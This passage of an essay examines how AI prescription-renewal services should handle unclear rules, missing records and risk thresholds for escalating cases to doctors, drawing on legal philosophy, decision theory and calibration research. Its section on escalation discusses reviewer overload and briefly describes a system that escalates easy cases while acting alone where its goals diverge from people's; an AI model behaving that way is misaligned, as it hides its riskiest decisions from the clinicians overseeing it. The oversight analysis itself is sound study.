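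The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he added that rules of interpretation can't remove the doubt, because they also use general words. If the Office defined routine monitoring as "a test at least twice a year", someone would still have to decide whether that meant the tests that guidelines recommend or the tests that doctors order.

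Hart also gave a reason that doesn't depend on language. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, so they haven't decided what they want in cases they haven't imagined. A council that bans vehicles has decided that quiet matters more than cars, but not whether it matters more than a child's electric toy car. If it fixes the answer in advance, it does so "in the dark". *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* therefore reads his argument as mainly about policy: officials should apply rules in a way that leaves room for later judgement. That reading is more useful for software, since a programmer can make any term exact. A program that counts two tests a year as routine has no borderline cases, but it may still let through the wrong drugs.

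In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied that even the easy cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots wanting to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule may not have been meant to exclude it. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger who nods off at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train has broken the law as worded, but it was meant for the man who has spread out his blanket and not yet fallen asleep.

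*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) summarizes Fuller as claiming that a rule's language alone can never determine an outcome. That seems too strong for prescription renewals, since a program can check whether a drug is on a list without any information about why the list exists. But Fuller was right that literal compliance can defeat a rule's purpose, as it could with the chlorthalidone requirement.

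Hart's explanation of why rules leave some cases unsettled applies well to AI systems, but his solution, letting an official choose, is harder to transfer. A judge hears both sides, sees that the rule is unclear and gives reasons for the decision. A program that handles thousands of requests a day may apply one programmer's reading of a rule to all of them without anyone realizing that the rule could be read another way.

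### Missing health records

A perfectly clear rule is no use if the data it needs is missing. Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since her doctor prescribed lisinopril. Her health record may contain the blood test that shows this, but the Surescripts dispensing record probably won't. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three ways to deal with such gaps:

| Option | What Doctronic must do | Case for it | Case against it |
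|---|---|---|---|
| A. Required | Renew only if it can retrieve the patient's record or she accepts a free telehealth appointment | Gives the best-informed decisions and comes closest to what critics want | Turns away patients who can't or won't do either |
| B. Encouraged | Recommend sharing the record or booking the appointment, and record the reason if she declines | Keeps the service open and shows what stops people from sharing records | Allows renewals without the missing information |
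| C. Not required | Nothing new | Adds no obstacles and tests the pilot as designed | Leaves the gap in place and collects no data about its causes |

The Office chose B for three reasons. It argued that A would add little safety, because the formulary already excluded the most sensitive drugs and doctors were reviewing every renewal in the first phase. It also noted that pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without a full record. Finally, it expected the pilot to produce valuable evidence on the safety of AI renewals and the obstacles to sharing records.

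The first reason is the weakest, because some sensitive drugs remained on the list and the doctors' review of every renewal is temporary. The comparison with existing practice is fairer, although the Office concedes that little national data exists on how carefully clinics review each refill.

The Office also seems to overstate the drawbacks of Option A. It cites national estimates that 9.7% to 25% of adults have no primary care provider, but these patients could still use the service if they accepted the free appointment. Only patients who had no retrievable record and also declined the appointment would lose access, and the Office doesn't estimate their number. However, the appointments would take up clinicians' time, and a video call can't replace a blood test.

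Varying the requirement by drug makes more sense than applying one option to the whole formulary, because a missing record matters much more for apixaban than for an antihistamine. The Office's laboratory preconditions would partly do this, since they would apply even under Option B.

The system could also act on patients' reasons for declining. The Office wants these reasons as research data, but they are also relevant to safety. A patient who has never had a regular doctor may need an examination, while one whose hospital uses incompatible software may only need help getting a copy of her results.

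### Guidelines that conflict

Doctronic's system compares patients' answers with clinical guidelines, and most guidelines deal with one disease at a time. Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, applied all the relevant guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Even with the simplest and cheapest treatments they could choose, she would take 12 medicines in 19 doses a day, costing $406 a month.

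Some of the advice conflicted. The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, while the diabetes guideline cautioned that some patients with advanced nerve damage should avoid it. Naproxen for her arthritis could raise her blood pressure and weaken the diuretic meant to lower it, and taking it with her daily aspirin increased the risk of bleeding.

Naproxen, lisinopril and metformin are among her 12 medicines, and all three are on Doctronic's formulary. If she asked for them one at a time, each renewal could comply with the guideline for the disease that drug treats, and the system would miss the problem unless it also checked the combination.

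Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015) point out that a single imaginary patient with carefully chosen diseases can exaggerate the problem. In *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, they instead compared the drugs recommended in 12 UK guidelines and found 133 potentially serious interactions involving drugs for type 2 diabetes, 111 for heart failure and 89 for depression. The diabetes guideline mentioned only two of its 133, and the heart failure guideline discussed none. "Potentially serious" refers to the severity of the harm, not its likelihood, so many of these interactions may rarely hurt anyone.

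Dumbreck and colleagues concluded that there were too many drug interactions for a printed guideline to list. A computer can easily check every pair, but deciding what to do about a match is harder, because doctors sometimes prescribe a risky combination deliberately and monitor the patient. A rule that blocked every listed interaction would interrupt treatments whose risks doctors had already considered.

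Clinical guidelines have been slow to move away from focusing on single diseases. *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* (Tseng, Brar and colleagues, 2025) found that 72% of 2,509 recommendations addressed only one disease. The guidelines dated from 2012 to 2018, though, so newer ones may be better.

Checking each guideline separately misses some conflicts. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) translated 12 Chinese guidelines into formal logic and used a solver to compare the rules. The guidelines covered SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the kidneys. About 91% of the conflicts arose only in patients who met the conditions of two rules at once. For example, chronic kidney disease is a good reason to give the drug and low blood pressure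 is a good reason to avoid it, so a patient with both gets opposite advice.

The solver can find such a conflict, but it can't determine whether protecting this patient's kidneys matters more than keeping her blood pressure up. A team could decide that the more restrictive rule always takes precedence, as prohibitions do in Cedar. That works when withholding the drug is harmless. When withholding it is also dangerous, the system should send a doctor both rules and the facts that triggered them.

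### Unforeseen events and incomplete contracts

Suppose a patient has taken the same blood-pressure tablets for years, then loses 25 kilograms using a weight-loss injection from an online clinic. Her blood pressure drops, so her old dose is now too strong. The injection isn't in the dispensing record, and when the system asks about recent changes in her health, she says she has never felt better. A team that wrote its rules before these injections became popular would probably not have thought to ask about them.

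Other events surprise only the people who designed the software. Sean Kelly, chief medical officer of the software company Imprivata, describes an agent that books an ultrasound for next week for a patient with new leg swelling. The swelling comes from a blood clot, which reaches the patient's lungs before the appointment. A doctor would have worried about a clot immediately. Designers can prevent many such failures by asking clinicians to review the rules, although clinicians can't foresee everything either.

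*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this problem to that of incomplete contracts, which economists have long studied. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't think of everything, drafting takes time and courts can't verify every fact. Sometimes the parties also leave a question open on purpose until they know more. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. The paper argues that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons.

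Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the difference between people and machines with a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker whose contract also leaves out vases walks around it. She knows that law and custom add implied terms to the contract, and that she may have to pay for the damage or lose her job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will also need to draw on norms from outside their stated objectives.

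Today's language models have absorbed a great deal of common sense, and one could probably explain why weight loss might make a blood-pressure dose too strong. But a human worker avoids breaking a vase partly because she would bear the cost, and software has no wages or licence to lose, so the incentive to be careful has to fall on the company. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting that clause and lifting a cap on damages (the greater of $200 or six months' fees) for renewal decisions.

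Economists also study who should decide cases that a contract doesn't cover. One standard result gives control to the party whose decisions, where the contract doesn't specify them, have the larger effect on joint profit. This is only a limited guide for Utah, because much of the harm from a bad renewal falls on a patient who didn't negotiate the agreement. A doctor responsible for her care is a better choice than the party with the most influence on profit.

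### How much to settle in advance

Since some gaps are unavoidable, a team has to decide which ones are worth closing. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, is fixed before people act. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", somebody decides afterwards what it required. A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply to each case.

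These costs imply that a rule is worth writing when:

number of cases × cost saved per case > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose doctors and programmers need 60 hours to write and test a rule about old blood panels, and a doctor needs six minutes to judge each case without one. After 600 cases, the rule will have saved as much time as it took to write and test. Reaching 600 cases takes 12 days if the question comes up 50 times a day, but 50 years if it comes up once a month.

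A busy AI system therefore justifies writing far more rules than a single clinic would. The rules can also be more complicated, because a program can check 40 conditions almost as easily as one. Kaplow treats a rule's level of detail as a separate question from whether to settle its content in advance. A rule that escalates everyone who takes ten or more medicines is precise but crude, since it includes stable patients and misses some fragile ones. A more detailed rule could sort patients more accurately without taking more of a doctor's time per patient.

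However, the calculation leaves out how much harm a mistake could do. A rare question may deserve a rule if a wrong answer could kill someone. Waiting until after the event to settle a standard is also riskier with software, because the system may repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone reviews the first case.

Hart also suggests that rules work best where one fact almost always outweighs everything else, as with the rule against killing, which has only a few recognizable exceptions. Suicidal thoughts are a good medical equivalent, and Legion's agreement rightly treats them as a hard stop. By contrast, the law requires drivers to take "reasonable care" because the right precautions vary too much to list. Whether a frail 80-year-old should keep taking a statin is closer to the driving case, because the answer depends on her other illnesses, life expectancy and wishes.

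### Escalating by default

In the remaining cases, sending every doubtful request to a doctor seems cautious, because a doctor can ask questions and weigh conflicting advice. But it also takes the doctor's time, makes the patient wait and, less obviously, makes the doctor less attentive.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop looking at them closely. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argues that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that overloaded reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need, and that the problem can go unnoticed for a long time before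 it causes a visible failure.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that escalating more cases can make a system less safe. Each escalation leaves the reviewer less attention for the others, so the system is safest when it escalates only some cases.

Escalating more requests to a human reviewer can mean catching fewer unsafe ones. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests a day, of which 20 are unsafe. It escalates the 100 most suspicious, which include 15 of the unsafe ones. At three minutes each, a doctor can read them in five hours, and she catches 14. If the system escalates all 1,000, reading them properly would take 50 hours, so she skims them and catches 10. The best escalation rate depends on how quickly reviewers tire, which a clinic could measure by mixing unsafe test cases into the queue.

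A system can raise many alerts and still miss cases it was meant to catch. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used model from the health-records company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In independent tests, the model missed many cases and raised so many false alarms that it caused alert fatigue.

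The system also has to recognize unusual cases. Software that outlines organs for radiotherapy can fail on uncommon anatomy, and sometimes outlines the wrong part of the body. Zhu and colleagues suggest requiring a doctor's review when the software's confidence is low or when the case has certain listed features, such as high-risk anatomy. The listed features are the more dependable trigger, because the software can be wrong even when its confidence is high. A renewal system could similarly escalate any patients who have recently left hospital, if it can reliably identify them.

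*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a limit on the rate of escalation. A system that exceeds the limit either loses some of its scope or needs a second person's approval. Narrowing the scope is better because a second approver adds work when reviewers are already overloaded, but it only helps if the excluded cases don't join the same queue. The paper also proposes recording the name of each person who approves an action, which helps assign responsibility but can't ensure that the person evaluated the case properly.

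A system that escalates often is not necessarily cautious. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a system could ask for help with easy decisions while acting alone on the ones where its goals differ from people's. Even a current renewal system could do this by accident if it is badly designed. An audit should check which cases the system escalated as well as how many.

### Refusing by default

Refusing a request doesn't add to a reviewer's workload. Refusal suits requests that are clearly outside a system's purpose, as well as simple failures that the patient can correct, such as a blurred photograph of a label. But a patient who is refused has to find another way to get her medicine, which may be a nuisance if she takes an antihistamine but is dangerous if she takes a blood thinner.

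Refusals are also harder to learn from than escalations. When a case is escalated, a doctor makes a decision that the company can compare with the system's, but a patient who is turned away may disappear from the data. A company that refuses doubtful cases should at least follow up a sample of these patients to find out whether they got their medicine. Where a gap in treatment is dangerous, the refusal should come with an urgent appointment, which in practice makes it an escalation.

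### Letting a model judge

A third option is to give a language model a written standard, such as "renew only if a careful doctor with this information would renew without asking anything else". The model can respond immediately, at any hour, and may detect an unusual event that no rule covers.

The main drawback of having an AI system apply a standard is that nobody can be sure how it will do so. Xie and Du asked several language models to find conflicts and redundancies between medical rules. The models found only 8% to 18% of the conflicts. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.298 on this task, compared with 0.861 for a system that translated the rules into logic and used a solver.

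This comparison probably overstates the solver's advantage. The researchers built the test from their own system's output and had experts correct it, so the test probably left out conflicts that the system never found. Models much stronger than GPT-5 have also appeared since. But the results show that a model with extensive medical knowledge can miss a contradiction between two rules it was given. The translation into logic was also unreliable. About 20% of the rules contained an error before people corrected them, and more than half of these errors came from lost context, such as a section heading that limited a recommendation to people with diabetes.

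Models are more useful for gathering missing information than for making the final decision. If a patient mentions that she feels "a bit light-headed lately", a model can ask when it happens and whether she has lost weight or started a new medicine. Her answers may trigger an exact rule, and if they don't, the doctor who receives the case will have less to find out. The model can do this without the power to approve renewals that the rules don't settle.

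### Building a record of decided cases

Courts deal with unclear rules partly by following earlier decisions. A renewal service could do the same by storing the facts of each escalated case and the doctor's decision and reason. When a question recurred, a clinical committee could turn the answers into a rule. Kaplow's calculation would help the committee decide which questions to settle first. Unlike the other remedies, this one should reduce the number of unclear cases over time.

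To apply a person's decision to later cases, the system needs to know the reasons for it. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to behave the same way. The boy can't tell from the example alone whether he must use the same hand or put the hat under his seat. Similarly, if a doctor renews chlorthalidone despite a 40-day-old blood panel, the system can't tell from the renewal alone whether 40 days is always acceptable or whether she accepted it because the patient's results had been stable for years.

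Writing down reasons takes time, and a tired reviewer's mistakes can become precedents. Two doctors may decide similar cases differently, and new evidence can make an old decision wrong. The committee should therefore review a group of cases before making a rule from them, and set a date to check it again.

Utah already has the beginnings of such a record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has considered flecainide, the blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone separately and proposed handling each differently. If it published its reasons for keeping apixaban on the formulary with a laboratory requirement while removing flecainide, people assessing the next drug would have a better guide than the phrase "routine laboratory monitoring".

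## Choosing where a risk threshold falls

A committee can learn from past cases which facts matter, but not how much risk is too much. Suppose a system that renews prescriptions estimates a 0.2% chance that sending one would be a mistake. Whether it should send it without review depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how much a review would cost, and how likely the reviewer is to catch the mistake. Doctors weigh similar factors when they decide how sure they must be of a diagnosis before treating it.

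### From treating a disease to escalating a case

Two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, gave the standard answer in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). It builds on a simpler threshold that they had published in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from Burkina Faso. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p, and the doctor has no more tests to run. Treatment leaves her better off by B if she has the disease and worse off by H if she doesn't. Treating and not treating are equally good when

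p × B = (1 − p) × H

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p = H ÷ (B + H)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, so the doctor should treat many patients who probably don't have the disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two real examples. Doctors may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it isn't very likely, but they want near certainty before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

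The 1980 paper adds the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and tests only in between, where the result could change her decision. Sending a case to a reviewer is much like ordering a test, since it uses resources, can give the wrong answer, and is worthwhile only if it might change what happens.

To adapt the idea to escalation, let p be the chance that the AI system's decision is wrong, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and q the chance that the reviewer catches an error. If the system acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If it escalates, somebody pays c, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cost p × (1 − q) × L. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

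p × q × L > c

so the threshold is c ÷ (q × L).

Suppose a review costs $15, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and an error costs $5,000 on average. The threshold is then 15 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000), or 0.375%, about 1 case in 267. If an error costs $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.0375%. For a prescription renewal with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a review prevents $4 of harm on average at the lower loss, so it isn't worth $15. At the higher loss, it prevents $40 of harm and is worth doing, even though the patient, the software and the doctor are the same.

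### Where the figures come from

A single figure for L can hide disagreements about how often errors kill and how much a death should count. An average loss of $5,000 might mean that one error in 2,000 kills somebody, that the team values a death at $10 million, and that the other errors do no harm. If one error in 200 is fatal, the average is $50,000. The team should record the rate of fatal errors and the value it places on a death separately, because clinicians can settle only the rate by collecting evidence. The team also needs a different L for each kind of drug.

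Patients may also value the same outcomes differently. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, consider people who have had a blood clot and must decide whether to keep taking an anticoagulant. The threshold for their risk of another clot is

weight on bleeding × risk of bleeding from the drug ÷ share of clots the drug prevents

If the drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots (again, illustrative figures), a patient who considers a serious bleed and a clot equally bad should take it when her risk of another clot is above 2.5%. If she considers bleeding twice as bad, her threshold is 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that many guidelines class a five-year recurrence risk above 30% as high and one of 3% or less as low, but that it isn't clear how anyone calculated these figures. Cutoffs like these imply a judgement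 about how bad bleeding is compared with a clot, even if nobody intended one.

The cost of a review includes the harm done by the patient's wait as well as the doctor's time. If the wait adds $45 of harm, c rises to $60 and the threshold to 1.5%. A needless escalation does less harm to someone with a week of tablets left than to someone who has run out.

If an overloaded doctor catches only half the errors (q = 0.5), the threshold rises from 0.375% to 0.6%. By this calculation, the clinic should send her fewer cases, although it might do better to hire another doctor.

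The formula also assumes that the reviewer never turns a right decision into a wrong one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies junior AI agents that can pass work to a senior one, drops this assumption and compares the two agents' overall chances of being right. If the reviewer in the example is wrong in 1% of all the cases she sees, the system should escalate only when its own chance of error is above 1.3% (1% plus $15 ÷ $5,000). This version suits a doctor who decides each case afresh, while the simpler formula suits one who checks a proposed renewal for specific problems and otherwise leaves it alone.

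### Other standards of acceptable risk

Minimising expected cost means adding up everyone's gains and losses, so enough small savings for other people can outweigh a serious harm to one patient. Many regulators of dangerous industries use other standards, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples.

A fixed ceiling rules out any risk above a set level, however hard it is to avoid. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The unit matters as much as the number. Suppose the ceiling is a 0.1% chance of a mistake per prescription renewal. A patient who takes five medicines and renews each every 90 days makes about 20 requests a year. If each request carries the maximum risk and the risks are independent, she has about a 2% chance of at least one mistaken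 renewal each year.

Another standard is equivalence to current practice, under which a new system is acceptable if it is no riskier than what it replaces. US nuclear regulators, for example, compared nuclear power with coal. For prescription renewals, the comparison is hard to choose. The same AI system could be more dangerous than current care for a patient whose doctor already reviews renewals carefully, but safer for a patient who has no doctor and may get no tablets at all. The baseline would also be hard to measure because there is little data on how clinics review refills.

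British safety law introduced a third standard in 1974, which requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics call the standard vague and argue that it encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation.

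These standards can lead to different decisions for the same patient. For example, suppose a renewal has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, an error would cause a $5,000 loss, and a $15 review prevents $8 of harm on average. The limits in the table are illustrative.

| Standard | Limit | Decision | Who bears the risk and the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 0.375% | Act alone | The patient bears the risk, while the company may keep the savings |
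| Fixed ceiling | 0.1% | Escalate | The patient's risk is capped, but she waits and somebody pays for the review |
| Equivalence to current care | Clinics err in 0.5% of renewals | Act alone | Patients bear today's risk on average, though some do worse than before |
| ALARP | Review unless it costs over three times the harm it prevents | Escalate | The company pays for the review, and the patient bears what risk remains |

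If the regulator sets the limit for gross disproportion at three times the saving, ALARP requires the review even though it costs nearly twice what it saves. In this example, that lowers the threshold from 0.375% to 0.125%. At a 0.45% chance of error, minimising expected cost would also require a review, but the system could still act alone under equivalence.

The expected-cost calculation is the best starting point because it shows which assumption determines the answer. But it's inadequate on its own when the company saves the $15 and the patient suffers the error. A fixed ceiling on the risk of severe harm would protect patients, and the calculation could set the threshold below that ceiling. Regulators could also lower the ceiling for frail patients, much as US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools and hospitals.

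Precedent is less useful for choosing the number itself. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and many use the same limit of a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, the yearly likelihood they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### Why a model's stated confidence is not p

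All four standards need an estimate of p. The easiest way to get one is to have the model output a confidence level and treat 99.8% confidence as a 0.2% chance of error. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that 99.8% of the decisions it makes with 99.8% confidence are right.

Suppose the system reports a 0.2% risk for each of 1,000 renewals, but the true risk is 2%. It handles them all without review and makes 20 mistakes. Reviewing all 1,000 would have cost $15,000 and caught 16 of those mistakes, preventing $80,000 of harm. If the system instead reports 2% when the true risk is 0.2%, it escalates all 1,000 and spends $15,000 to prevent $8,000 of harm. Overconfidence therefore costs $65,000 in this example, compared with $7,000 for underconfidence. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost.

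Models answering medical questions estimate their own errors much less accurately than a threshold of 0.375% requires. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions from 20 specialties. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 12.7 for GPT-4o. Across specialties, it ranged from 4.1 points for skin conditions to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Even the 6-point gap is 16 times the example's threshold. The gap may be smaller among the answers a model is most confident in, but a model that reports whole percentages can't express a risk between 0% and 1%.

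Confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which cases to escalate. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 older models and found that each model's average confidence differed by less than six points between right and wrong answers. The weaker models also tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B got 46% of the questions right with about 76% confidence, while GPT-4o got 74% right with 63% confidence.

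*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that the probability a model assigned internally to its answer predicted errors better than the confidence it stated in writing, for every model tested. But small models remained badly overconfident, and some companies don't give customers access to these probabilities.

A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may also become poorly calibrated when the right answer is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 was very well calibrated on 500 medical questions, answering 83% correctly with 81% confidence. They then replaced the right answer to each question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, and its average confidence was still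 69%. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time, but with 86% confidence.

This test is somewhat unfair to the models, because the questions were missing only the right answer. They still contained all the clinical information, so "insufficient information" wasn't really true. Another part of the experiment is closer to a renewal with a missing blood test. Warning GPT-5 that details might be incomplete lowered its confidence by about one point at most. This result is also hard to interpret, since the warning was false and ignoring it didn't make the answers worse.

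Stronger models, which are probably better calibrated, have since replaced all of these. But exam questions are a weak guide to renewals. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which isn't about medicine, found that overconfidence increased as tasks became harder, so good results on easy cases don't carry over to difficult ones. The September 2026 review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

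### Leaving the escalation decision to the model

A company that skips the estimate and lets the model decide when to escalate will get whatever threshold the model happens to have. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to make predictions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, and told them how accurate such predictions usually are. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano still escalated half when it was 91%. A company that swaps one model for another could therefore change its risk threshold without realizing it.

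Without the accuracy figure, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated overall, since its escalations implied 80% accuracy and it achieved 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some comments, and these errors roughly cancelled out. A clinic that checked only overall calibration could miss a similar problem with one group of drugs.

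After researchers trained a small model to compare the expected costs step by step, it made nearly every escalation decision correctly, even on a task it hadn't trained on. However, it relied on the accuracy figure in the prompt, and its score fell to about 84% without it. The model had learned to apply a threshold, which is much easier than estimating p and takes one line of code in ordinary software.

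A team can improve the estimate by comparing the model's past confidence with its actual results and correcting for the difference. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models that judged from written descriptions whether spots on the lung were cancerous. Using the corrected scores, the system settled 76.5% of cases with a language model and sent the rest to specialist image software. The paper also proves that better calibration brings such a system closer to the best possible rule for deciding which cases to pass on. But the correction requires cases with known answers, and the number needed grows quickly as the acceptable risk shrinks.

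### Conformal risk control

With conformal risk control, a team doesn't need the confidence scores to be accurate. It uses past results to choose a cut-off that keeps errors below a target on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe the general method, which a renewal service could apply as follows:

1. Collect n past requests for which doctors have established the right decision, leaving out any that the team used to train the system.
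2. For each possible confidence cut-off, count the requests that the system would have handled alone and got wrong.
3. Choose the most permissive cut-off for which (errors + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is no higher than the target.

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next request is an error. It also sets a minimum amount of data. To keep unreviewed errors to at most 0.375% of requests, the service needs at least 266 past requests, even if the system made no errors on them. A target of 0.0375% requires at least 2,666. At one request per patient, the 250-patient first phase of Utah's pilot would provide slightly too few requests even for the 0.375% target.

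The guarantee has three main conditions. New requests must come from the same mix as the old ones, which stops being true if the service adds drugs or attracts older patients. The loss from one case must have a maximum, and a stricter cut-off must never increase the loss. Counting only wrong renewals satisfies the last condition, but counting the harm from delays may not, because a stricter cut-off makes more patients wait. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can miss its target by a wide margin when this condition fails. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of these cases, provided that the procedure is stable, which roughly means that adding or removing one case hardly changes the result.

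Moving to a new group of cases is the biggest practical danger. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. The results missed the target in 14 of 16 trials. Kotte also gives a useful check to run beforehand. If a system is wrong on a share μ of cases, and at most a share α of those it handles alone may be wrong, it must pass on at least

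(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

of all cases. A system that errs on 5% of requests and has a target of 0.375% must therefore escalate at least 4.6% of them, and it can get by with so few only if its confidence scores pick out the errors perfectly.

A guarantee that holds on average can also leave the sickest patients unprotected. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related method on the records of 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. At first the method would have sent every patient for human review. After the researchers adjusted the scores to match the death rate in this group, the share needing review fell to 42.5%, but on average 39% of the patients who died would have been released without review. The method's usual measure of reliability fell only from 91.7% to 91%, because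 most patients survived and the method did well on them.

Setting a separate cut-off for the patients who died reduced missed deaths to 1.7%, but it sent nearly 96% of all patients to review because there were too few deaths to calibrate it properly. The study was small and used old records, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the underlying problem is general. If 2% of renewal requests are unsafe, a system can approve every request and still meet a 2% target. A renewal service should therefore also measure what share of the unsafe requests it approves.

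### Risk thresholds for whole models

AI developers face a harder version of this problem when they decide whether to release a model. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a developer might, for example, limit how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They recommend using such risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. For instance, a developer would decide how much extra risk of a biological attack is acceptable, work out how a model could contribute to one, and estimate how capable the model would have to be to exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer relies mainly on it when deciding whether to release the model.

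This approach is indirect because testers can measure what a model can do much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Risk thresholds are still useful because they put different dangers on a common scale. Without that scale, a developer could unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

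The main objection is that nobody can estimate rare harms well. There are few past incidents to count, so the estimates depend on models and expert judgement, and some routes to disaster may not have occurred to anyone. It takes about three million uses without an accident to be 95% confident that accidents happen less than once in a million uses. A company with a fixed limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different experts estimate each step towards an attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that no single expert controls the result. This makes manipulation harder, but the estimates are multiplied together, so if five are each three times too low, the combined figure is 243 times too low. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

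By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, but no developer seemed to have set clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Sixteen companies had just promised at a summit in Seoul to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes commitments that depend on what a model can do. Such commitments are consistent with relying mainly on capabilities, but outsiders can't judge whether a threshold is strict enough unless the developer also states the level of risk behind it.

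Single actions are easier in one respect, because a renewal service handles enough requests to count its common mistakes and apply a risk threshold to them directly. For rare, severe harms, the indirect approach makes sense here too. Suppose a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner costs $50,000 on average, and nobody can show that the chance of a mistake is below 0.0375% for any group of patients. The hospital can then require a doctor to review every renewal of that drug, so the software doesn't need to estimate p.

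## Testing the limits in stages and revising them

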